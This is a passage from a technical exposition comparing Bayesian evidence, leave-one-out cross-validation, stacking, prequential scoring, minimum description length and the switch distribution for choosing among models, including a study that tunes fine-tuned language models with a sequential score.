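The last argument does little to answer the examples. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for the uncertainty changes nothing in these examples, because the idealised data make every held-out prediction equally good. Stacking does give the always-heads law a weight of 1, but after any number of heads, however few. In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) ask whether two white swans should establish that all swans are white.

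They also constructed an example in which stacking weights are misleading. A coin lands heads in 10 of 20 tosses, and three models put its probability of heads below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99 but a stacking weight of 0. When one head is held out, the other tosses contain 9 heads and 10 tails, so the middle model gives heads a probability of 0.479. An equal mixture of the two extreme models gives every held-out toss a probability of 0.498, because their errors cancel. The mixture predicts well, which is what stacking was designed for, as Gronau and Wagenmakers note, but its weights don't show which model is plausible.

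Their objection that leave-one-out uses later observations to predict earlier ones is less convincing, because by the Fong–Holmes identity the evidence is a sum of scores that do the same.

They consider the distinction between M-open and M-closed illusory. A prior over models, like a prior over parameters, only expresses relative plausibility given some background knowledge, and neither prior requires one of the options to be exactly true. Anyone who rejects probabilities for models because none of the models is exactly true should also reject posterior predictions, which Bayesian leave-one-out depends on. This is a good defence of assigning the probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model with the highest probability will predict best.

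Gronau and Wagenmakers also believe that some simple laws are exactly true. For example, in an experiment on extrasensory perception, a computer can show exactly half the pictures on each side of the screen in random order. If nobody has extrasensory perception, the chance of a correct guess is exactly one half. In a third commentary, Richard Shiffrin and Suyog Chandramouli suggested comparing models that do not overlap, such as one where the probability of heads lies inside a narrow interval around 1/2 and one where it lies outside. Leave-one-out is then consistent, because the two models no longer make the same predictions in the limit.

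### Which question the scientist is asking

Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, doubts that toy examples can settle the matter, but gives one in which the Bayes factor leads to a poor conclusion. Suppose a law, modelled as a coin that always lands heads, holds in all but one of $n$ cases. The always-heads model gives this dataset zero probability, while a model with a uniform prior on the probability of heads gives it $1/(n(n+1))$, so the Bayes factor against the law is infinite, however large $n$ is. Yet a practical scientist would consider the law nearly right and the uniform prior a poor description.

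Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that one black swan does refute the claim that all swans are white, and that a scientist who keeps the law must have a different model in mind, such as "almost all swans are white". The example also does not separate the two methods. When leave-one-out holds out the one black swan, the law gives it zero probability, so the law's score is minus infinity. Navarro herself calls the example silly, and uses it to argue that such demonstrations reveal little about real problems.

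Her more important argument is that scientists want theories that extend to new experiments, and that neither score measures this. She and Michael Lee modelled how people judge the similarity of nine items that varied in shape and colour. The best statistical criterion they could find selected a representation with four dimensions. When people had to sort the same items into categories, models based on that representation did badly, and good predictions required six dimensions. The categorisation task let people attend to a single feature, such as whether an item was a circle, and the four-dimensional representation had no separate dimension for it. More similarity ratings would not have revealed this.

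The participants largely agree on the mathematics. They disagree about whether the candidates are likely to include a true model, and whether the aim is to find it. For the 100-sided die, a gambler who has seen 100,000 rolls can use either model, since the flexible one predicts only about 0.0005 log units per roll worse. An inspector checking whether someone has altered the die has a reason to prefer the Bayesian evidence, because the two models imply different things about what a close look at its faces would reveal.

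For prediction, the recent trend is to make the larger model safe to use instead of choosing between models. In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) simulated regressions with 100 observations and one input variable whose true effect ranged from 0.01 to 1. When the effect was very small, the model without the variable predicted slightly better, even though the true effect was not zero. Once the effect reached about 0.3, the model with the variable was clearly better. Every method of selecting or averaging the two models did worse than the larger model over some range in between. The losses were largest for a rule that included the variable only if the Bayes factor exceeded 6, which is equivalent to a prior probability of about 86% that the effect is zero.

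Riha and colleagues trace much of the apparent benefit of small models to careless priors on large ones. If a regression has 100 standardised, uncorrelated variables and each coefficient has an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1, the prior standard deviation of the predicted outcome is 10. With one variable it is 1. Each prior looks reasonable on its own, but together they put most of the probability on extreme predictions. Riha and colleagues recommend priors that keep the variance of the predictions stable as variables are added, for instance by reducing each coefficient's prior standard deviation to 0.1 here. In their simulations, large models with such priors usually matched or beat the selected smaller ones, and when they did worse, the difference was usually negligible.

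These results come from additive models and mostly from simulated data. Nearly equal models are also difficult to compare by leave-one-out cross-validation. Vehtari and colleagues advise checking the uncertainty of the difference, but the usual normal approximation to that uncertainty can be poorly calibrated when the models make very similar predictions, when they are misspecified, or when the dataset is small (Vehtari's 2025 case study, *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*).

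## Bayesian comparison of algorithms by sequential prediction

A random forest has no prior, so it has no evidence in the usual sense. But the only thing Bayes' rule requires from each candidate is the probability it assigned to the data. Dawid's prequential approach gives this probability for any algorithm that makes probabilistic predictions, with or without parameters.

### A joint probability from any algorithm

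Put the observations in order. The algorithm issues probabilities for the first outcome before it has any data, trains on that outcome, issues probabilities for the second, trains on both, and so on. Multiply the probabilities that it gave to the actual outcomes:

$$P_{\mathcal A}(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal A(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})(y_i).$$

This product is a proper probability distribution over sequences. For any fixed first $n-1$ outcomes, the last forecast sums to one over the possible values of $y_n$, so summing the product over $y_n$ removes the last factor. Repeating this for $y_{n-1}$ and so on leaves a total of one. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call this correspondence a fundamental insight, because every distribution over sequences gives a forecasting strategy and vice versa. In regression and classification, each forecast is conditional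 on the outcome's inputs and the earlier cases.

The algorithm must never give zero probability to something that can happen. A coin predictor that uses the observed frequency of heads gives tails zero probability when every toss so far has landed heads. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts fixes this and gives exactly the same forecasts as the uniform-prior model. For most other models, a smoothed estimate behaves much like a Bayesian prediction but does not match it exactly.

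Give each of $M$ algorithms a prior weight $w_k$. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as usual:

$$w_k(y)=\frac{w_k\,P_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(y)}.$$

Under Dawid's principle, an algorithm's weight can be interpreted as how much to rely on its forecasts. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) summarises the principle as judging a sequence of forecasts by how well they predict, without committing to a single joint distribution. Taken literally, a random forest's weight would be the probability that outcomes are drawn from that forest's forecasts, and nobody believes they are.

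### Five outcomes and two algorithms

Algorithm A learns from each outcome and gives five successive outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Algorithm B gives each of them 0.6. The two algorithms start with equal weights, and the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of their probabilities.

| Outcome | A | B | Mixture | Weight on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.455 |
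| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.645 | 0.493 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.699 | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.660 |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.078 | 0.114 | |

By the fifth outcome A is predicting far better than B, but its weight is only 0.66 because its first forecast was worse than B's and its third only slightly better. If A and B kept assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the observed outcomes, A's weight would pass 0.9 after four more outcomes.

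### The mixture is never far behind the best algorithm

The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is $\sum_k w_k P_k(y)$. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the best algorithm. With equal weights $w_k=1/M$,

$$P_{\text{mix}}(y)\ \ge\ \frac1M\,P_{\text{best}}(y)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\ln P_{\text{mix}}(y)\ \le\ -\ln P_{\text{best}}(y)+\ln M.$$

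An average also cannot exceed its largest member, so the mixture's total log loss (the negative log score) is between 0 and $\ln M$ above the best algorithm's. In the example, the gap is $2.17-1.89=0.28$, and the upper limit is $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

The proof assumes nothing about the data, whereas the hold-out bound derived earlier required independent draws. The outcomes may depend on each other, drift over time or come from an opponent who knows the algorithms. With 20 algorithms and 1,000 outcomes, the mixture loses at most 3.0 log units to the best algorithm in total, or 0.003 per forecast.

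The bound applies to the forecasts the mixture made along the way and does not by itself limit the loss on the next case. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the analyst can get a guarantee for new cases by averaging the $n$ forecasting distributions that the mixture used. Because the log loss is convex, this average has an expected loss at most $\ln M/n$ above the best algorithm's average expected loss over the sequence. That benchmark is weak because it includes the best algorithm's early forecasts, which were based on very little data.

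### Sequential scoring against cross-validation

Cross-validation over all splits ignores the order of the data, but a sequential score generally depends on it unless the algorithm is an exchangeable Bayesian model. For example, suppose a coin predictor gives 90% to the side in the lead and 50% to each side when they are tied. For three heads and a tail, the product of its predicted probabilities is 0.0225 in half of the orders and 0.0405 in the other half. The uniform-prior model gives 0.05 in every order, so its Bayes factor over this predictor is either 2.2 or 1.2, depending on the order.

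When the order of the data is arbitrary, the analyst can average over many random orders. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.0315 here and still defines a distribution over datasets, because each order defines one. Averaging the logarithms, as in cross-validation, gives 0.0302 after exponentiating, but the results no longer sum to one over all datasets.

Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026), in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, took a shortcut in November 2026. Their method updates a ridge regression one observation at a time, and they wanted a score for choosing its penalty. The usual sequential score depended on the order and was numerically unstable when they maximised it. They kept only its last term, averaged over all orders, which is the leave-one-out log score per observation, as in the Fong–Holmes identity. This score takes only one fit, because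 the leave-one-out prediction is

$$\hat y_{-i}=y_i-\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction from the full fit and $h_i$ measures how strongly observation $i$ pulls its own prediction. For the six readings along a bar, $h_i=1/6$ and the mean is 4, so the prediction for the first reading is $3+1\times\tfrac65=4.2$, as the direct calculation gave. In their experience this score chose better settings than the full sequential one. It has given up the early forecasts entirely, so a Bayes factor is no longer available from it.

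When data arrive in time order, the advantage shifts to sequential scoring. Scoring a weather forecaster by leave-one-out would require her forecast for today given tomorrow's weather, which she and her computer program may be unable to produce. Sequential scoring needs only the forecasts she made. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) gives this example in support of Dawid's weak prequential principle, that the quality of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued.

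**Refits.** Retraining before every outcome is expensive. The table counts trainings for 1,000 observations, leaving out the final fit to all the data.

| Scheme | Trainings | Observations processed | Training sizes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, every outcome | 999 | 499,500 | 0 to 999 |
| Sequential, retrain at 10, 20, 40, …, 640 | 7 | 1,270 | 10 to 640 |
| Ten-fold | 10 | 9,000 | 900 |
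| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |

The second scheme follows *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), which retrains a neural network from scratch only at chosen points and uses it to forecast the whole next block. The product of the forecasts is still a probability distribution. But the last 360 outcomes are forecast by a network trained on only 640, which understates how well the algorithm predicts with more data. A third option is to keep training one network as the data arrive while mixing in old examples. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, found that on image datasets this compared well with block-wise retraining once they took the amount of computation into account.

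Unlike ten-fold cross-validation, the full sequential score includes forecasts made from very little data. An analyst can leave the first few out of the score, as with conditional evidence. In the five-outcome example, leaving out the first two raises A's weight from 0.66 to 0.70.

**Other losses.** Cross-validation accepts any loss. Dawid proposed comparing sequential totals under other losses too, and nothing stops an analyst from doing so, but the $\ln M$ argument uses the logarithm. Squared error keeps a similar guarantee if forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Weight each algorithm in proportion to $e^{-L_k/2}$, where $L_k$ is its total squared error so far, and forecast with the weighted mean. The function $e^{-(y-f)^2/2}$ is concave in the forecast $f$ over this range, so the mean forecast does at least as well, on this scale, as the weighted average of the algorithms. Multiplying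 over the outcomes gives

$$L_{\text{mix}}\le L_{\text{best}}+2\ln M.$$

These weights are a case of general Bayesian updating. For absolute error the argument fails, and the standard guarantee grows with the number of forecasts, as $\sqrt{n\ln M/2}$. With 20 algorithms and 1,000 forecasts, it is 39, compared with 6 for squared error. Grünwald and Roos note that researchers who study such guarantees mostly use them for prediction rather than for choosing models.

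### The link to data compression

According to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it. This leads to the same score, because any probability distribution $P$ over sequences has a lossless code that describes a sequence $y$ in about $-\log_2 P(y)$ bits. Algorithm A's code for the five outcomes takes 2.73 bits and B's takes 3.68.

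The receiver doesn't need the fitted parameters because she has the same algorithm. She decodes the first outcome, trains on it to reproduce the sender's forecast for the second, and uses that forecast to decode the next part of the message. If training involves random steps, the sender and receiver must share those too. Using one bit to name A and then using A's code would take 3.73 bits. The mixture takes 3.13, so it gives a shorter message when the sender doesn't know in advance which algorithm will predict better.

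Grünwald and Roos describe the minimum description length principle as close in spirit to cross-validation, except that it predicts each observation only from earlier ones and uses only the log loss. It is also broader than Bayesian model comparison, since the evidence is only one of several codes it allows. Another code assigns each dataset its best-fit probability divided by the sum of best-fit probabilities over every possible dataset. For four coin tosses that sum is 3.22, so a sequence of three heads and a tail gets $0.105/3.22=0.033$, less than the evidence of 0.05 under a uniform prior. But this code's probability is always within a factor of 3.22 of the best fit, while the evidence is 5 times smaller than the best fit when all four tosses match. The code also requires knowing $n$ beforehand, because its probabilities depend on it. Two heads in a row have probability 0.4 if two tosses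 are planned and 0.397 if three are planned.

A sequential score also penalises forecasts that leave out the uncertainty in the estimated parameters. Suppose readings have variance 4, a model wrongly fixes the variance at 1, and the algorithm forecasts with a normal distribution centred on the mean of the $m$ readings so far. Each forecast then loses about $4/(2m)$ on average relative to the best distribution in the model, which adds up to about $2\ln n$, or 13.8 log units after 1,000 readings. If the algorithm widens each forecast to variance $1+1/m$, as Bayesian prediction with a flat prior does, the total drops to about $\tfrac12\ln n$, or 3.5. Grünwald and Roos report a theorem that essentially no estimator can avoid the penalty in general if it always forecasts with a member of the model. Two algorithms that fit the same family equally well can therefore get quite different scores.

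Description length also penalises an algorithm that has the dataset written into its code and so forecasts every outcome perfectly. Five yes-or-no outcomes have 32 possible sequences, so there are 32 such algorithms. If an analyst cannot say beforehand which to include, she has to spread the prior over all of them, and together they give any sequence a probability of 1/32, or 0.031. That is lower than the probability A or B gives the observed sequence. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) makes the penalty explicit for neural networks by adding to the score the length of a program that specifies the architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameters and everything else that training requires. Researchers usually leave this term out when the candidates are similar, which is reasonable for two learning rates but less so for two pipelines that someone has adjusted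 by hand on the same data.

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that a sequential code must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the network and the data. A short code would then imply a simple network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) proves a version of this. It shows that the excess of the sequential loss is an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters, relative to the distribution over parameters that the training algorithm itself produces on those inputs.

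### Slow starters and the switch distribution

The $\ln M$ bound compares the mixture with the best single algorithm, but sometimes no single algorithm predicts well throughout. Van Erven and colleagues predicted *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The larger model predicted better after that, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. Until then, the Bayesian mixture kept most of its weight on the simpler model. Its total stayed within one bit of the better model's, as the bound guarantees, but a well-timed switch between models would have saved about 40,000 bits.

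Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon, and the evidence lagged in the same way in the Fourier example. Their remedy, the switch distribution, puts the prior on schedules that say which algorithm to use when, instead of on algorithms. In the simplest version, the analyst starts with B and may change to A once, before outcome $i$, with prior probability $\pi(i)=1/(i(i+1))$:

$$P_{\text{sw}}(y)=\sum_{i}\pi(i)\;P_B(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\;P_A(y_i,\dots,y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

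Terms with $i>n$ correspond to using B throughout. A trains on all the data from the beginning, but its forecasts before the change are not scored.

The best schedule for the five outcomes uses B for the first and A for the rest. Its product is 0.181, higher than for either algorithm alone. The switch distribution assigns the sequence probability 0.146, compared with 0.114 for the plain mixture. Part of this gain comes from the prior, which allows changes only from B to A and gives A a total probability of 5/6 of being in use by the fifth outcome. A plain mixture with weight 5/6 on A would assign 0.139.

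Not knowing when to change algorithms adds little loss. By the argument for the $\ln M$ bound, the switch distribution's excess loss over any schedule is at most the negative log of that schedule's prior probability. For a change at character 100,000, this bound is about 33 bits, while switching reduces the loss by 40,000 bits. The general version allows any number of changes among any number of algorithms. Once the algorithms' forecasts are available, its running time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of algorithms.

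Van Erven and colleagues proved that choosing a model this way is consistent under conditions slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. They also proved that its forecasts reach the best possible worst-case rate in some problems where no finite model is true, such as choosing the number of bins in a histogram. The best number of bins grows with the sample, so an ordinary Bayesian mixture has to catch up again at every increase, and earlier theory suggests that it loses a logarithmic factor as a result. Yang's theorem on consistency and efficiency still holds. Van Erven and colleagues suspect that their results are compatible with it because they hold the truth fixed and add up the loss over all sample sizes, while Yang allows the worst case to change with the sample size. Grünwald and Roos later wrote that the method "almost" solves the dilemma, with a loss in prediction of order $\log\log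 n$.

Some subjective Bayesians objected to the switch distribution. If $P$ is the distribution that generates the data, the average of $Q(y)/P(y)$ over datasets is at most one for any rival $Q$, so the chance that $Q$ beats $P$ by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$. Someone who believes the ordinary mixture should therefore be almost certain that the switch distribution will not beat it by 40,000 bits. If it does, they argued, the models or priors were bad and she should replace them. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but think that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people with imperfect models should use them as well as they can. That answer seems right for prediction. The switch distribution is also itself a Bayesian mixture, which narrows the dispute, because a Bayesian who expects large models to predict poorly at first can adopt it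 as her prior.

### Tuning language models without a validation set

Fine-tuning a language model means continuing its training on examples of one task. It requires choosing settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and with only 30 examples, few can be set aside for validation. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (December 2025) replaced cross-validation with a sequential score. For each new example, they record whether the model answers correctly before training it on that example for the number of steps prescribed by the combination of settings being tested. One run gives both a score for that combination and a finished model. Comparing their 15 combinations therefore takes 15 training runs, whereas fivefold cross-validation would take 75, plus one more to train the final model with the best combination.

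They tested this on three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and 23 reasoning tasks. Most tasks had 150 examples for training and tuning, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing only. They compared plain fine-tuning with a combined method that also puts a few solved examples in the prompt during training and use. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the average test accuracies, with uncertainties of about two points, were:

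| Training and choice of settings | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, 150 | Combined, 30 | Combined, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, settings chosen per task by sequential score | 52.8% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| Sequential training, one setting for all tasks | 49.8% | 60.2% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary training, one setting for all tasks | 53.2% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 78.7% |

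The researchers chose the single setting in the last two rows by its test results, which gave it an unfair advantage. Choosing a setting for each task by its sequential score still added 9.5 points to plain fine-tuning with 150 examples. It made little difference to the combined method, which is less sensitive to its settings.

The methods in the last two rows choose settings the same way but train differently. Plain fine-tuning scored 3.4 points lower with 30 examples and 7.9 lower with 150 when the examples were fed in one at a time instead of drawn freely from the whole set. Tuning the settings for each task recovered about as many points. The experiment didn't include ordinary training with settings chosen per task by cross-validation, which is the method the sequential score is meant to replace. The results therefore show that tuning with a score that takes little compute can work about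 as well as using a single setting picked with the help of test data, but not that the score chooses as well as cross-validation would.

The sequential score is also a poor estimate of final accuracy, because it includes answers the model gave after seeing almost no data. For plain fine-tuning of the same model, the average sequential accuracy was 61.2%, against 69.7% on the test data. Bornschein and colleagues use the score only to rank settings, and report test accuracy separately. Even the ranking could favour a setting that learns quickly over one that ends up better (the catch-up problem). Ranking the settings without the first 20 or 30 answers would be an easy way to check for this, and would need no further training. The $\ln M$ guarantee does not apply to their ranking, because they scored accuracy.

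## Is cross-validation non-Bayesian?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, remark that people often see cross-validation as highly non-Bayesian, although Dawid pointed out close connections in 1984. Whether cross-validation is non-Bayesian depends on how strictly we define "Bayesian". In the full sense, a Bayesian expresses uncertainty as probabilities, updates them only by conditioning on what she observes, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and here it can be the log score or minus the squared error.

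Few working Bayesians meet all of these requirements. Sterkenburg and Grünwald separate a subjective stance, in which the prior encodes someone's beliefs, from a pragmatic one, in which the analyst assumes the model is right but chooses the prior for convenience or for good worst-case behaviour. They think most practitioners are pragmatic. Some of the criticisms of cross-validation apply equally to pragmatic Bayesians.

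### No probabilities for the candidates

Cross-validation returns a score for each candidate and no probability that the candidate is true. That would be a gap if the candidates were hypotheses. But nobody thinks that a random forest or a ridge regression is true or false. They are things an analyst can do with data, and Bayesian decision theory requires probabilities for the outcomes of acts, not for the acts. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs the probability that each will work, and "the probability of the drug" means nothing. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* sets up model selection in this way, with the candidates' predictive distributions as the available actions. (An analyst who wants weights on algorithms can get them from sequential prediction.)

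The charge has more force when the analyst does believe that one candidate is true. Take the four coin tosses again, with equal prior odds on the fair coin and the uniform-prior model. After three heads and a tail, she has 5/9 on the fair coin, so her probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\tfrac59\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{31}{54}\approx0.574.$$

By her own beliefs, the expected log score of the next forecast is −0.693 if she uses the fair coin, −0.701 if she uses the uniform-prior model, and −0.682 if she announces the model-averaged forecast of 0.574. Leave-one-out also ranks the fair coin above the uniform-prior model, but by 0.092 instead of 0.008, and it does not score the averaged forecast. In this M-closed case she can do the Bayesian calculation directly, so she doesn't need cross-validation as a substitute.

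### Random folds and the likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, all the information the data carry about a parameter is in the shape of the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each parameter value. Bayesian updating follows this principle because it uses the data only through the likelihood. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) illustrates the principle with two experimenters who each toss a coin twelve times and get nine heads and three tails. One had planned to toss twelve times, and the other had planned to stop at the third tail. If $\theta$ is the probability of heads, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ for both. But a one-sided test of whether the coin is fair gives a p-value of 0.073 for the first and 0.033 for the second, because a p-value also depends on outcomes that were not observed, and these differ between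 the two plans.

Leave-one-out passes this test because it uses only the twelve tosses that occurred. The uniform-prior model leads the fair coin by 0.61 log units under either plan.

K-fold cross-validation has a different problem, which is that its score can change with the random division into parts, as it did for the six readings along a bar. Two analysts with the same data, models and loss may disagree because their computers divided the data differently. Wang and Pericchi likewise note that a Bayes factor built from one training sample depends on which sample is used. The natural reply is that a random division is a numerical shortcut for the average over all divisions, much as MCMC draws are a shortcut for an integral, and using MCMC does not make a posterior non-Bayesian.

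But leave-one-out, which involves no randomness, can still violate the likelihood principle. Suppose two sets of 100 readings both have a mean of 0.3, but the first has a sample variance of 1 and the second has a sample variance of 2. We compare a model with its mean fixed at zero to one with a free mean, and both models assume a variance of 1. The likelihood function for the mean has the same shape for both sets, so with a prior width of 1 the Bayes factor is 8.6 either way. With a very wide prior, the free mean's leave-one-out lead is 3.5 for the first set and 3.0 for the second, because the formula given earlier subtracts half the sample variance.

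I think this favours leave-one-out, at least for someone who doubts the models. The principle applies within a model, and a sample variance of 2 suggests that both models assume the wrong variance. If the variance is really 2, the sample mean is only 2.1 standard errors from zero instead of 3, so the lead should be smaller. An analyst who is certain that the variance is 1 should ignore the sample variance, and the objection still applies in her case.

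Statisticians also disagree about the likelihood principle itself. Allan Birnbaum proved in 1962 that it is equivalent to two milder principles combined: sufficiency, which lets the analyst keep only a summary that carries all the information about the parameter, and conditionality, which tells her to ignore experiments she might have run but did not. Leave-one-out violates sufficiency in the example above. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) defends methods that violate the likelihood principle, arguing that someone confident in the sampling model or stopping rule need not give up efficiency to satisfy it.

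### Data held back from training

Cross-validation is also criticized for wasting data that the evidence would use, but the winning algorithm is usually trained on all the data in the end. Cross-validation can also train on more data during the comparison than the evidence does. By the Fong–Holmes identity, with 100 observations, the evidence scores predictions made from 49.5 observations on average, whereas ten-fold cross-validation always trains on 90.

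The real drawback is the bias described earlier, which comes from testing algorithms that have trained on less data than the winner will. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) cites a correction that Burman published in 1989. The analyst scores the fold-trained predictors and the fully trained predictor on the whole dataset, then subtracts the amount by which the fold-trained predictors' average error is higher from the cross-validation error. For the averaging algorithm with 100 normal readings, twofold cross-validation gives an average error of 1.0200. The correction subtracts 0.0100 on average, leaving 1.0100, which is exactly the expected error after training on all 100. It does not remove the extra variance that comes with few folds.

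### Coherence and long-run error

Cross-validation at one fixed held-out size is not a coherent score in Fong and Holmes's sense, because only the evidence adds up consistently as data arrive. They also think it inappropriate to learn under one criterion and score under another. But Bayesian decision theory separates learning from choosing. An insurer can update her beliefs about claims by Bayes' theorem and still rank premiums by profit. Likewise, an analyst can choose by a fixed-size score if that matches her goal, but it would be a mistake to multiply such scores from successive batches as though they were Bayes factors.

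Cross-validation is usually justified by a guarantee about error over repeated datasets, but a Bayesian wants a guarantee for the dataset she has. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls guarantees of the first kind "backwards" because they hold the unknown truth fixed and average over datasets, even though the analyst knows the dataset and not the truth.

Part of the answer is that a guarantee that holds for every distribution also holds under every prior over distributions. For 20 candidates and 1,000 held-out observations, the earlier bound put the excess loss below 0.116 with probability at least 95%, whatever distribution the data came from. A Bayesian who assumes only that the observations are independent draws from some distribution must therefore expect, before seeing the data, that her posterior probability of a larger excess will average at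 most 5%. She must also give at most a 10% chance to seeing a dataset that raises that posterior probability above one half. She needs a prior to work out whether her own dataset is one of these, because the bound alone does not determine it.

### One winner or an average

Basic cross-validation selects one candidate, while a Bayesian averages over all of them. But the Bayesian weights concentrate on one candidate as data accumulate, even if every candidate is false.

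Suppose forecaster A always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and forecaster B always gives it 0.3. A coin lands heads 60 times in 100. B's total log score is −86.5 and A's is −98.4, so equal prior odds become about 150,000 to 1 in favour of B. The Bayesian average now gives heads a probability of almost exactly 0.3. An equal mixture of the two forecasts gives heads 0.6 and scores −67.3.

Stacking finds that mixture. As Vehtari and colleagues present it, the weights solve

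$$\max_{w_k\ge0,\ \sum_k w_k=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_{k}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

The predictions have to be held-out ones. With in-sample predictions, a candidate that memorises the data would take all the weight.

The super learner, a method from Mark van der Laan and co-authors, extends this to any algorithms and losses. For the 1,000 house sales, the analyst would proceed as follows:

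1. Run ten-fold cross-validation on the nearest-neighbour rule, ridge regression and boosted trees, and keep each algorithm's held-out prediction for every sale.
2. Find the combination of the three columns of predictions that comes closest to the actual prices.
3. Retrain all three algorithms on all the sales, and combine their predictions in the same way.

Valdes and colleagues describe the general method as cross-validation over a set of combining functions. If the set contains only "use algorithm 1", "use algorithm 2" and so on, the result is ordinary selection. If it contains weighted averages of the algorithms' predictions, the result is stacking. Their own version lets the choice depend on the inputs. In a house-price example, it divides a map into three regions and uses a different small decision tree in each. A richer set of combining functions can fit more situations, but it can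 also more easily fit chance features of the held-out predictions.

As the example of the three coin models showed, stacking weights are not the probabilities that the models are true. A Bayesian can still arrive at the same weights by treating the mixture as a single model whose weight is an unknown parameter. For A and B, a uniform prior on the weight gives a posterior that peaks at one half, which is the stacking solution. When the candidates learn from the data, the match is no longer exact, because stacking retrains each candidate for every held-out observation.

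### The expected-utility argument

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith gave a positive Bayesian argument for cross-validation in their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*. The textbook chapter *Cross-validation and Bayes factors* works through it. The analyst wants the candidate with the highest expected utility on a new observation $\tilde y$:

$$U(k)=\int u\big(p_k(\cdot\mid y),\,\tilde y\big)\;\pi(\tilde y\mid y)\,d\tilde y.$$

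Here $p_k(\cdot\mid y)$ is candidate $k$'s forecast after training on the data $y$, $u$ is the utility of that forecast once $\tilde y$ is known, and $\pi(\tilde y\mid y)$ is the analyst's belief about $\tilde y$.

The choice of $\pi$ depends on the situation. In the M-closed case, it is the average of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, as in the coin calculation. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) also describes an "M-completed" view, in which the analyst judges the candidates by a reference model. She can take the expectation under that model and look for a simpler candidate that predicts nearly as well.

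In the M-open case she has no model to take the expectation under. Bernardo and Smith's proposal is to use the data in its place. If the observations are exchangeable and there are many of them, the dataset without observation $i$ is a good stand-in for the full dataset, and $y_i$ is a good stand-in for a new observation. This gives

$$U(k)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u\big(p_k(\cdot\mid y_{-i}),\,y_i\big),$$

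the leave-one-out score. For two Bayesian models under the log score, the comparison reduces to a geometric average of Bayes factors, each of which tests the models on one observation after training on the rest. For the four tosses, the factors for the uniform-prior model against the fair coin are 1.2 for each head and 0.4 for the tail. Their geometric average is 0.91, so the choice is the fair coin.

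The argument applies equally well to a random forest scored by squared error, because it doesn't depend on using the log score or on the candidates being Bayesian.

### Can held-out data replace a belief?

The substitution fails when the data happen to leave out something important. Suppose a coin lands tails once in 1,000 tosses on average. There is a 61% chance that 500 tosses contain no tails. Every held-out toss is then a head, so the model "always heads" gets a perfect leave-one-out score, although its true expected log score is minus infinity. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure near edge cases. They accept the higher variance of cross-validation to avoid trusting any model of future data.

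The argument also has a logical gap. By the law of large numbers, the held-out average approaches the expectation under the distribution that produces the data, but expected utility is an expectation under the analyst's beliefs. To make the argument fully Bayesian, she needs beliefs under which that expectation equals the held-out average.

Donald Rubin's 1981 Bayesian bootstrap comes close to giving cross-validation a Bayesian justification. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the observations, which amounts to giving them random whole-number weights. Rubin instead drew weights that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) explains that a summary computed with such weights is a random draw from its posterior distribution, given an uninformative prior on the process that produced the data. Each observation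 has the same weight on average, so for predictors that are already trained, the posterior expected utility is the plain average of their utility over the held-out cases.

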